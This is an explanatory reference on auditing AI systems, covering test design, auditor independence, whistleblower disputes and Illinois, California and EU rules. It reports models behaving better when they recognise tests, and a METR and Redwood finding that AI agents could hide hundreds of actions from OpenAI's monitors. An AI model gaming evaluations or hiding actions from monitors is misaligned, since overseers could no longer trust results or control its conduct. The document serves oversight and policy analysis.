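A test is a poor guide to a system's ordinary behaviour if the system behaves differently when tested. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal as an example of a manipulated benchmark. Software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests.

An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Evaluators have found that recent models can often tell tests from real use, and that some behave better when they recognize a test.

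In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.28%, although the rate in real use is 1%. Running more tests would reduce the random error but leave the estimate near 0.28%.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is to build tests from real conversations and compare the model's replies with those it gave real users, as Juniper's auditors could. Auditors with access to a model's written reasoning can also look for mentions of being tested and report those cases separately. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Sampling replies to real users avoids this problem, but it won't show how the model would handle a dangerous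 request that nobody has made yet.

### Evidence in different hands

Imagine that a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out an allergy. The model's developer can see the request and the summary, but not the full record or the patient. The company that sold the system to the hospital knows that a doctor approved the summary in four seconds. The hospital knows that the patient had a severe reaction, but may blame the doctor. Each has part of the explanation but no reason to ask the others for the rest.

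Police may likewise find a fraudulent message without knowing which model wrote it, while the model's developer has a record of a request for a polite email to a customer. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully observe a complex AI system. Internal teams know most about the technology, while users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

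One remedy is to share reports of incidents. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that sharing information about incidents, near misses and security threats would be effective. But these are opinions, and only 8% of the experts worked in industry. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that companies would carry it out well.

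Shared records of AI incidents need to separate harms from test results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) is about NewsGuard's audit. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to see whether AI was doing more harm would count some test results as harms, and the count would rise whenever researchers ran more audits.

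Auditors can sometimes estimate how many cases no one recorded by comparing lists that overlap. In an invented example, police identify 200 cases of AI fraud, banks identify 300, and 60 appear on both lists. The police found 60 of the banks' 300 cases, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of all cases, there were about 1,000 in total. The real number is probably higher, because large and obvious frauds are more likely to appear on both lists.

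The problem is worst for open-weight models. People can download these models and run them on their own computers, so no company has a central record of how they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring an important potential advantage of closed models. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals more about a user's intentions than any single request. They add that developers have published too little to show how well this works in practice.

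One proposal would require everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover companies that run open models for customers, but not someone running a copy at home. Counting downloads doesn't help much either, since one copy might serve a million people and another nobody.

For open models, auditors have to look for evidence of use out in the world. Stanford HAI describes a project in which researchers used known cases of AI errors in legal documents to calibrate software that detects AI-written text. They then used the software to track the spread of AI in four US state court systems. This method doesn't depend on any provider's logs, but it can't show by itself whether the courts are worse off.

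### When people disagree about the standard

Auditors can disagree even when they have all the evidence. In the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, ProPublica and the developer (then called Northpointe) judged the same data by different standards. Vadlamani and colleagues show that AVOIR, a tool for checking claims about fairness, supports both sides.

An invented example shows how both can be right. A tool labels the people in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk.

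| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| How many of them reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| People with a low-risk label | 500 | 800 |
| How many of them reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| How many of them had a high-risk label | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which is the kind of fairness the developer claimed. But among people who don't reoffend, those in Group A are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk, which is the kind of unfairness ProPublica reported. More data wouldn't settle the argument, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same in both can't also have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders across the groups.

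Safety is harder to define than fairness. US regulators have numerical guidelines for fairness, such as the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. Vadlamani and colleagues say much work on AI safety instead assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

In NewsGuard's audits, too, whether chatbots improved between 2024 and 2025 depends on whether refusing to answer counts as a failure. A refusal might be a small inconvenience to someone asking about an election rumour but could be dangerous to someone asking about an evacuation order.

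An auditor can't use statistics to resolve disputes over which standard to apply, but can keep them from being confusing. The auditor should choose a main standard before seeing the results and also report the results under the main alternatives. If a system fails under all of these standards, the dispute doesn't change the verdict. If the verdict depends on the standard, somebody with the authority to weigh one group's interests against another's has to decide which one to use.

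### Surveys, simulations and experiments

Surveys are the cheapest way to learn about harms that logs don't record, and they can reach people who use open models at home. But people often misjudge what AI does for them. In the biology trial, participants without chatbots became more convinced over time that chatbots would have helped, while participants with chatbots became less convinced that chatbots did help. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A survey of people who had never tried chatbots for laboratory work would probably have overstated their value. Surveys also miss misinformation that people still believe, because they don't know it is false.

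Simulations can produce results in days and include situations too dangerous to create in real life. An auditor could have thousands of artificial users ask a chatbot for medical advice, then vary the users' ages or how much they trust its answers. The results depend on the behaviour that the designer gave those users, so a simulation whose users can't become dependent on the chatbot will never find dependence. Before relying on a simulation, auditors should check whether it can reproduce the result of an experiment that its designers hadn't seen. The biology trial would be a good check, since models that outperformed experts on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory.

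A field experiment is usually the best way to establish cause. A company might randomly give half its users a stricter safeguard and compare what happens to the two halves. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare harm from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. A popular chatbot has enough users, but its owner doesn't know which of them later went to hospital. Comparing users also misses the harm they do to other people. If half of an app's users can make deepfakes, their victims may be in either half or may not use the app at all.

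Staged rollouts can help with this. Companies usually stage a release to gather evidence before it reaches everyone, but if they release a feature to whole regions at different times, the regions still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that complaints of fraud rise from 40 to 70 per 100,000 people in regions that have a new feature, and from 40 to 55 in regions still waiting for it. Of the increase of 30 in the first regions, 15 would probably have happened anyway, so the best estimate of the feature's effect is 15 more complaints per 100,000 people.

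A company that releases a feature region by region should choose the order at random, because the estimate of the feature's effects will be wrong if the company starts where it expects the least trouble. The later regions also have to wait long enough for slow harms to appear in the earlier ones, which costs the company money. Once every region has the feature, the comparison group is gone, and auditors who arrive a year later can't recreate it, so auditors need to agree on the rollout with the company before it begins.

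## How auditors stay independent and what follows a bad finding

Auditors need a company's cooperation for much of their work. Those who return to the same company understand its systems better each time, but they also have more to lose by criticising it. A rough formula shows why:

**expected cost of a bad report = profit per audit × number of future audits × rise in the chance of losing the client**

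Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 on each audit, expects to do ten more for the same client, and thinks reporting a bad finding would raise the chance of losing all ten by 30 percentage points. Reporting it would then cost the auditor $600,000 on average. On a one-off job, the auditor would lose nothing, except perhaps work from other companies that want a lenient auditor.

Returning auditors face pressures besides money. They may have to admit that their last conclusion was wrong, as Juniper's auditors did when they found that the first audit had missed more than half of the likely cases. The company also learns what they usually test.

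Factory audits provide some evidence that auditors are more lenient with factories they know. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Some factories may have improved between visits, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

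### Changing the auditor

The simplest remedy is rotation, which requires a company to change its auditor after a set period. In the last audit before a change, the number of future audits in the formula is zero. The auditor also knows that a successor will soon review the files.

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that rotating auditors can work, at least when one person replaces another within the same firm. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied China's rule that the partners in charge of an audit must rotate. In a 2014 paper, they found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first.

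Replacing the whole firm seems to have bigger drawbacks. In 2015, Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues reported on Italy, where listed companies had to change audit firms every nine years. New firms worked extra hours in the first year, and the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. An AI company may release and retire several models in three years, so an auditor who needed that long to learn its systems would struggle to keep up.

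Rotation can also make audits harder to compare, because new auditors like to use their own tests. To make comparison easier, the outgoing auditors could hand over their private questions, scoring rules and records. A cheaper compromise is to keep the same firm, change the lead auditor every few years, and have a second team redo part of each audit without seeing the first team's conclusions.

A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before an auditor can take a job with a former client, or before a company's former employee can audit it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors may hope to work for the companies they assess, and that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time.

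Requiring a long wait between working for an AI developer and auditing one would exclude many of the people who know the technology best. Beth Barnes, for example, founded the non-profit evaluator METR after three years at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. A ban on owning shares in the audited company would exclude fewer people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists such a ban among its conditions for independence.

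### Changing who pays and who chooses

Rotation doesn't help much if companies can keep choosing lenient auditors. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They say research on financial auditing finds that such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that suit management.

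The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

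Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It's also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent.

Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the independent non-profit running it would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that a leading company would pay about $10–50 million if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. But if the contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's reports could all stop paying.

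Governments could also do the audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are severe and a few firms dominate the market. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, and that private auditors do much of the rest under public oversight. They didn't measure which systems work best, so their comparison is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

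| Arrangement | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New lead auditor | Familiarity and loyalty to old conclusions | The firm still wants the client's fees |
| New audit firm | Dependence on future fees | New auditors need time to learn the system |
| Cooling-off period | Hopes of a job with the client | Fewer experts can do audits |
| Pooled funding | Direct payment by the client | Companies could withhold money together |
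| Assignment by a third body | Shopping for a lenient auditor | That body needs expertise and independence too |
| Public auditors | Commercial pressure | Governments need many expert staff |
| Inspection of auditors | Careless or lenient work | It finds bad audits only afterwards |

The last row also has a precedent in finance. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. An AI overseer could rerun a sample of each auditor's tests and look for auditors who rarely find problems. The policy non-profit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, an approach California has begun to adopt. Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but a company could still pick the most lenient licensed one.

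Even an auditor who takes no fee depends on the company for access. METR didn't accept payment for its report on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, but it needed OpenAI's permission to read the company's internal records. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A donor-funded evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and only a right of access that the company can't revoke would remove that reason.

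### There aren't many auditors

Rotation also requires other auditors who can take over. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a field of mostly small organisations and a few big accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

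METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in March 2024. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. It has since raised several times that combined total, so it may now be shorter of skilled people than of money.

Repeated audits need many more people than one-off audits. Suppose an audit takes four people three months. A group of 40 auditors could then do 40 audits a year, enough to check 20 products every six months. That schedule would leave little time for event-triggered audits or research. METR has already placed six people at Anthropic alone, according to Reuters.

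The products that need auditing also go far beyond those of a few AI developers. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. In a statement quoted by CNBC, the company acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

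### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the reason was their contacts with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both statements.

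Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations.

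The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news story about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had hired as a contractor for the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with him on the Signal app. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

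The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check what someone shared. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account either.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking to auditors. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to do so. He has a stake in this dispute, but the fear is plausible. An auditor who returned to OpenAI might get less candid answers and mistake them for improvement. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help honest employees whichever account is true.

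On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the fired researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups.

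### Legal protection

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) treats protection from retaliation as one of five parts of a good audit system, and considers giving auditors legal immunity and special access to evidence. The other four parts concern how auditors choose their targets, how independent they are, what professional standards they follow, and what must happen after an audit, such as publishing the results.

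The paper also describes what can happen without such protection. Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The hiring company HireVue controlled how consultants' findings became public, which compromised the reporting on their audit.

A company can suspend the accounts of researchers who test its product without an invitation, or sue them for breaking its terms of service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to do either to people doing research in good faith.

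Lawmakers and companies have adopted only parts of this. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't obviously cover research on bias or emotional dependence. A 2025 California law protects certain AI safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

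Some auditors have gained protection through contracts instead. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. Reviewers with less access to the company, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. An auditor that uses its contractual rights too boldly may lose them when the contract comes up for renewal.

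### What happens after a bad finding

The auditor usually tells the company first, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. But a company with unlimited time may never fix it. Project Zero, a Google security team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven if attackers are already using it. AI auditors could set similar deadlines before they start, when neither side knows what they will find. If the same flaw probably affects other models, their providers need to know too. If people are already getting hurt, the auditor should be free to immediately warn regulators and the companies that deploy the system.

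METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The company then has to choose a remedy, which could be tightening the safeguards, restricting some uses or users, or withdrawing the model. The harshest remedy isn't always the most effective. Juniper's second audit estimated that every week, 300 teenagers in serious distress got a bad response that nobody else noticed. If better safeguards cut the rate of bad responses from 5% to 2%, that number would fall to 120.

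Now suppose that Juniper's maker bans everyone under 18 instead. Of the 10,000 teenagers in serious distress, 2,000 lie about their age and stay, 4,000 move to a rival that responds badly 10% of the time, and the rest stop using chatbots. Each week, Juniper would give 100 bad responses and the rival 400. If nobody else notices in 60% of these cases, there are still 300 unnoticed cases a week. Only 60 of them would be at Juniper, down from 300, so an auditor who looked only at Juniper would conclude that the ban was a great success.

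The auditor can explain such trade-offs but probably shouldn't design the remedy, because they would then be judging their own work at the next audit.

Somebody also has to check that the fix works. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published. Rerunning the failed tests isn't enough. A hypothetical system might fail 20 of 100 attack prompts before a fix and none of them afterwards, but still fail 15 of 100 new prompts that use the same trick in different words. Auditors should also repeat these checks at later audits in case an update undoes the fix.

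If a company won't fix a serious problem, the auditor can withdraw its earlier favourable conclusion, but only a regulator or a court can force the company to act. California's attorney general began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says that it published a technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that it is being singled out for a problem every major AI lab has.

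### When withdrawal is impossible, and when it hurts

A company can stop serving a closed model within minutes. It can't withdraw a model whose weights it has released, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them and run the model offline. The developer can delete the official download and change the licence for future users, but this won't affect copies people already have.

A bad finding about an open model therefore has to be useful to people other than its developer. Hosting companies can stop offering the model, and banks or software firms can prepare for the attacks it makes easier. The developer can also hold back the weights of its next model until auditors have tested it through an API for a while.

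Withdrawing a closed model can also harm its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and people protested again.

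OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an audit, but users would have lost much the same things either way. It's hard to know how much weight to give the protests, because the people most dependent on GPT-4o were probably among the most upset. Their distress is real, but it is also partly evidence of the harm an auditor would worry about. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show that these users would be better off without the model, because its participants had volunteered to give up AI.

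Unless the danger is urgent, a company can give people notice, let them save their conversations and withdraw the model in stages. Choosing at random which users lose access first would let auditors measure whether removal helped or hurt.

### Whether audits make people too confident

Some critics think outside audits do more harm than good. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who fears extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that independent evaluations have helped AI companies. A company can use a favourable audit to reassure customers and politicians even if the audit hardly tested what concerns them.

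Raji and colleagues describe how the face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's method. The claim did not address the lawsuits about where Clearview got its photographs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Redwood researcher Alex Mallen warns that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings.

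Repeating an audit can increase false confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 20% chance of containing a serious problem, and that each audit would find it half the time. After one clean audit, the chance falls to about 11%. If the audits are independent, four clean ones reduce it to about 1.5%. But if every audit uses the same tests, which always catch half of the possible problems and always miss the rest, the chance stays at about 11% after any number of clean audits. A customer who assumes that four such audits were independent may underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

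Defenders of audits reply that auditors can publish what they tested, what they couldn't see and when the conclusion expires. This would help a careful reader of the four reports, who could see, for example, that none of them included long conversations. It helps much less if the company advertises only the verdict. Auditors could require companies to quote the scope and expiry date with the verdict, and publicly correct those that don't.

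Auditors also have to be free to state the limits of their audits. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

Audits don't always reassure people. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack alarmed people far outside the AI industry, and according to The Wall Street Journal, it laid the groundwork for a national panic about AI safety. This is decent evidence against the view that outside evaluators only protect AI companies from criticism, though the investigation followed a public disaster and may not resemble a routine audit.

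The critics' political argument is harder to answer. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and encouraged them to work with outside auditors, while signalling that he would leave the companies alone. Expiry dates, which can stop customers from relying on old audits, don't prevent a government from treating voluntary audits as a substitute for regulation.

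## What laws and company commitments require, and what existing audits show

New York City, the European Union and Illinois have passed laws that require regular outside audits of some AI systems or of the companies behind them. In most cases, the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed certain rules, some of which the company wrote itself. A company can pass such an audit even if its product has become more dangerous, because checking for that is not part of the auditor's assignment.

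### Illinois: a yearly check on compliance

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit rules cover companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework.

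The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models. It can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), a company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

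The act does not require the auditor to test a model or estimate its current risk. If a company commits in its framework to a new risk assessment every six months, the auditor can check that the company carried one out. If the company commits only to an assessment before release, it can pass the audit every year without doing another. The company also explains in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

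Other parts of the act do deal with change. Companies must review their frameworks every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also send Illinois a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state may therefore get more recent information about the models a company uses itself than about the ones it sells.

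The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The harm from Juniper, the invented chatbot whose user base became much younger, wouldn't meet this definition because it is spread over thousands of separate conversations.

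Companies don't have to count the risk from information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion covers information in a textbook but not information available only from a rival's chatbot, so a company can't cite one dangerous release to argue that the next adds little marginal risk.

### California: credentials, but no duty to be audited

California instead regulates the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The news organisation CalMatters reproduces both (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

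Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" audits from 2029. These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, which could help people compare successive audits. Each report must list what the auditors didn't assess and what access they lacked.

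SB 813 creates a second, voluntary credential. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organisations if they show, among other things, that they know how to assess the risks of an AI system in operation. The law explicitly doesn't require any company to hire one.

Lawmakers weakened both bills before passing them:

- An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.
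- An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether the AI system met minimum requirements such as safety and reliability. The final law refers to internal controls, which an auditor can examine without ever testing the system.
- A still earlier version of SB 813 would have helped certified companies in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

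The last of these changes is probably an improvement for a product whose setting shifts over time. A court can now take into account that the facts behind a certificate may have changed months before an injury, even if the certificate was still valid that day.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an order bringing forward the state's deadlines for setting up independent AI audits. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and the efforts of AI agents to defeat companies' security measures. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, instead of in 2028 and 2029.

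The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to amend the law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals, which include requiring the leading AI companies to host a verification organisation in their labs for regular audits and having outsiders verify the companies' safety filings. The order did not impose either measure. On-site auditors could reassess risk as circumstances changed, at least when the changes were visible from inside the company.

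### Europe: regular updates and yearly audits

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risks from its model are acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reason to believe something has seriously undermined this explanation. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months.

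A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed. That exception could be a problem in a case like the invented table at the start of this reference, where expected harm tripled in a year although nobody had altered the model or its tools. The developer would still have to update its report if it learned that its explanation no longer held, but it would have to notice this without a fixed date to prompt it.

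The code also normally requires independent evaluators to test a model before release, but a developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as one already on the market or if it can't find anyone qualified. After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model and give some outside evaluators free access to it, including to versions with fewer safeguards. The code doesn't require any outsider to return at set intervals and reach an overall verdict.

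The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring that. Its rules for the largest services cover online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These companies must assess the risks of their services, including harm to children and to people's mental well-being, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. At least once a year, each company must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations, including whether it assessed the risks properly.

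The act applies to some chatbots. X is a designated platform, so its duties cover Grok's functions within X, and the Commission's investigation of the sexualised images is based on those duties. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it, and the duties begin four months after designation. Juniper has only 5 million weekly users, so it would probably be too small to be designated.

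### Bills that would go further

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would introduce AI audits nationwide. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is more demanding than checking whether the company followed its protocols. In mid-September 2026, the bill was still before Congress, and OpenAI supported the audits without endorsing the rest of the bill.

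Illinois would let a company comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law required outside audits of the company's assessment of catastrophic risks. That requirement is arguably stricter than the compliance audit Illinois itself requires.

A Massachusetts Senate bill is closest to the recurring audit this reference describes. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version. Four months is within the range of intervals that the simple cost formula gave, but the inputs to that formula were invented.

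The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of whether to have independent verification organisations assess AI systems, including what this would cost and whether the state could license these organisations.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

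1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers deployment as well as training, which allows for recurring audits. But it is voluntary, sets no standards for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish audit findings. An auditor could satisfy the third layer by confirming that a monitoring system worked as designed, even if the system never checked for emotional dependence.

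The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a public promise may be easier to enforce than it looks, because the Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that broke it. Cato also likes that companies can choose auditors without government licensing. But it points out that the accord doesn't say who decides whether controls are "robust", and that a company that never signed has made no promise to enforce. The second gap matters for risks that depend on the setting, since the most dangerous new model might come from a company that hasn't signed.

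Anthropic's policy is more specific. As rewritten in February 2026, it commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers what its models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm and how well its protections work. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that used it, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

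Such a reviewer judges whether the company's argument holds, which is more useful than checking whether it followed its procedures. The reports also come often enough to take account of new tools and attack methods. But they focus on catastrophic risks, and Anthropic chooses the reviewers and could change the policy again.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. METR staff already work at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress is harder to judge because METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, before Altman made the pledge.

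This table compares the main rules and commitments, including New York City's Local Law 144, an older hiring-software law that already has a track record.

| Rule | Who is checked | By whom | How often | Against what | Does the outsider have to reassess current risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Large developers of advanced models | Auditor chosen by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | The act and the developer's framework | No |
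| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit or need one under another law | Registered auditors, some with an extra credential | No set interval | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No |
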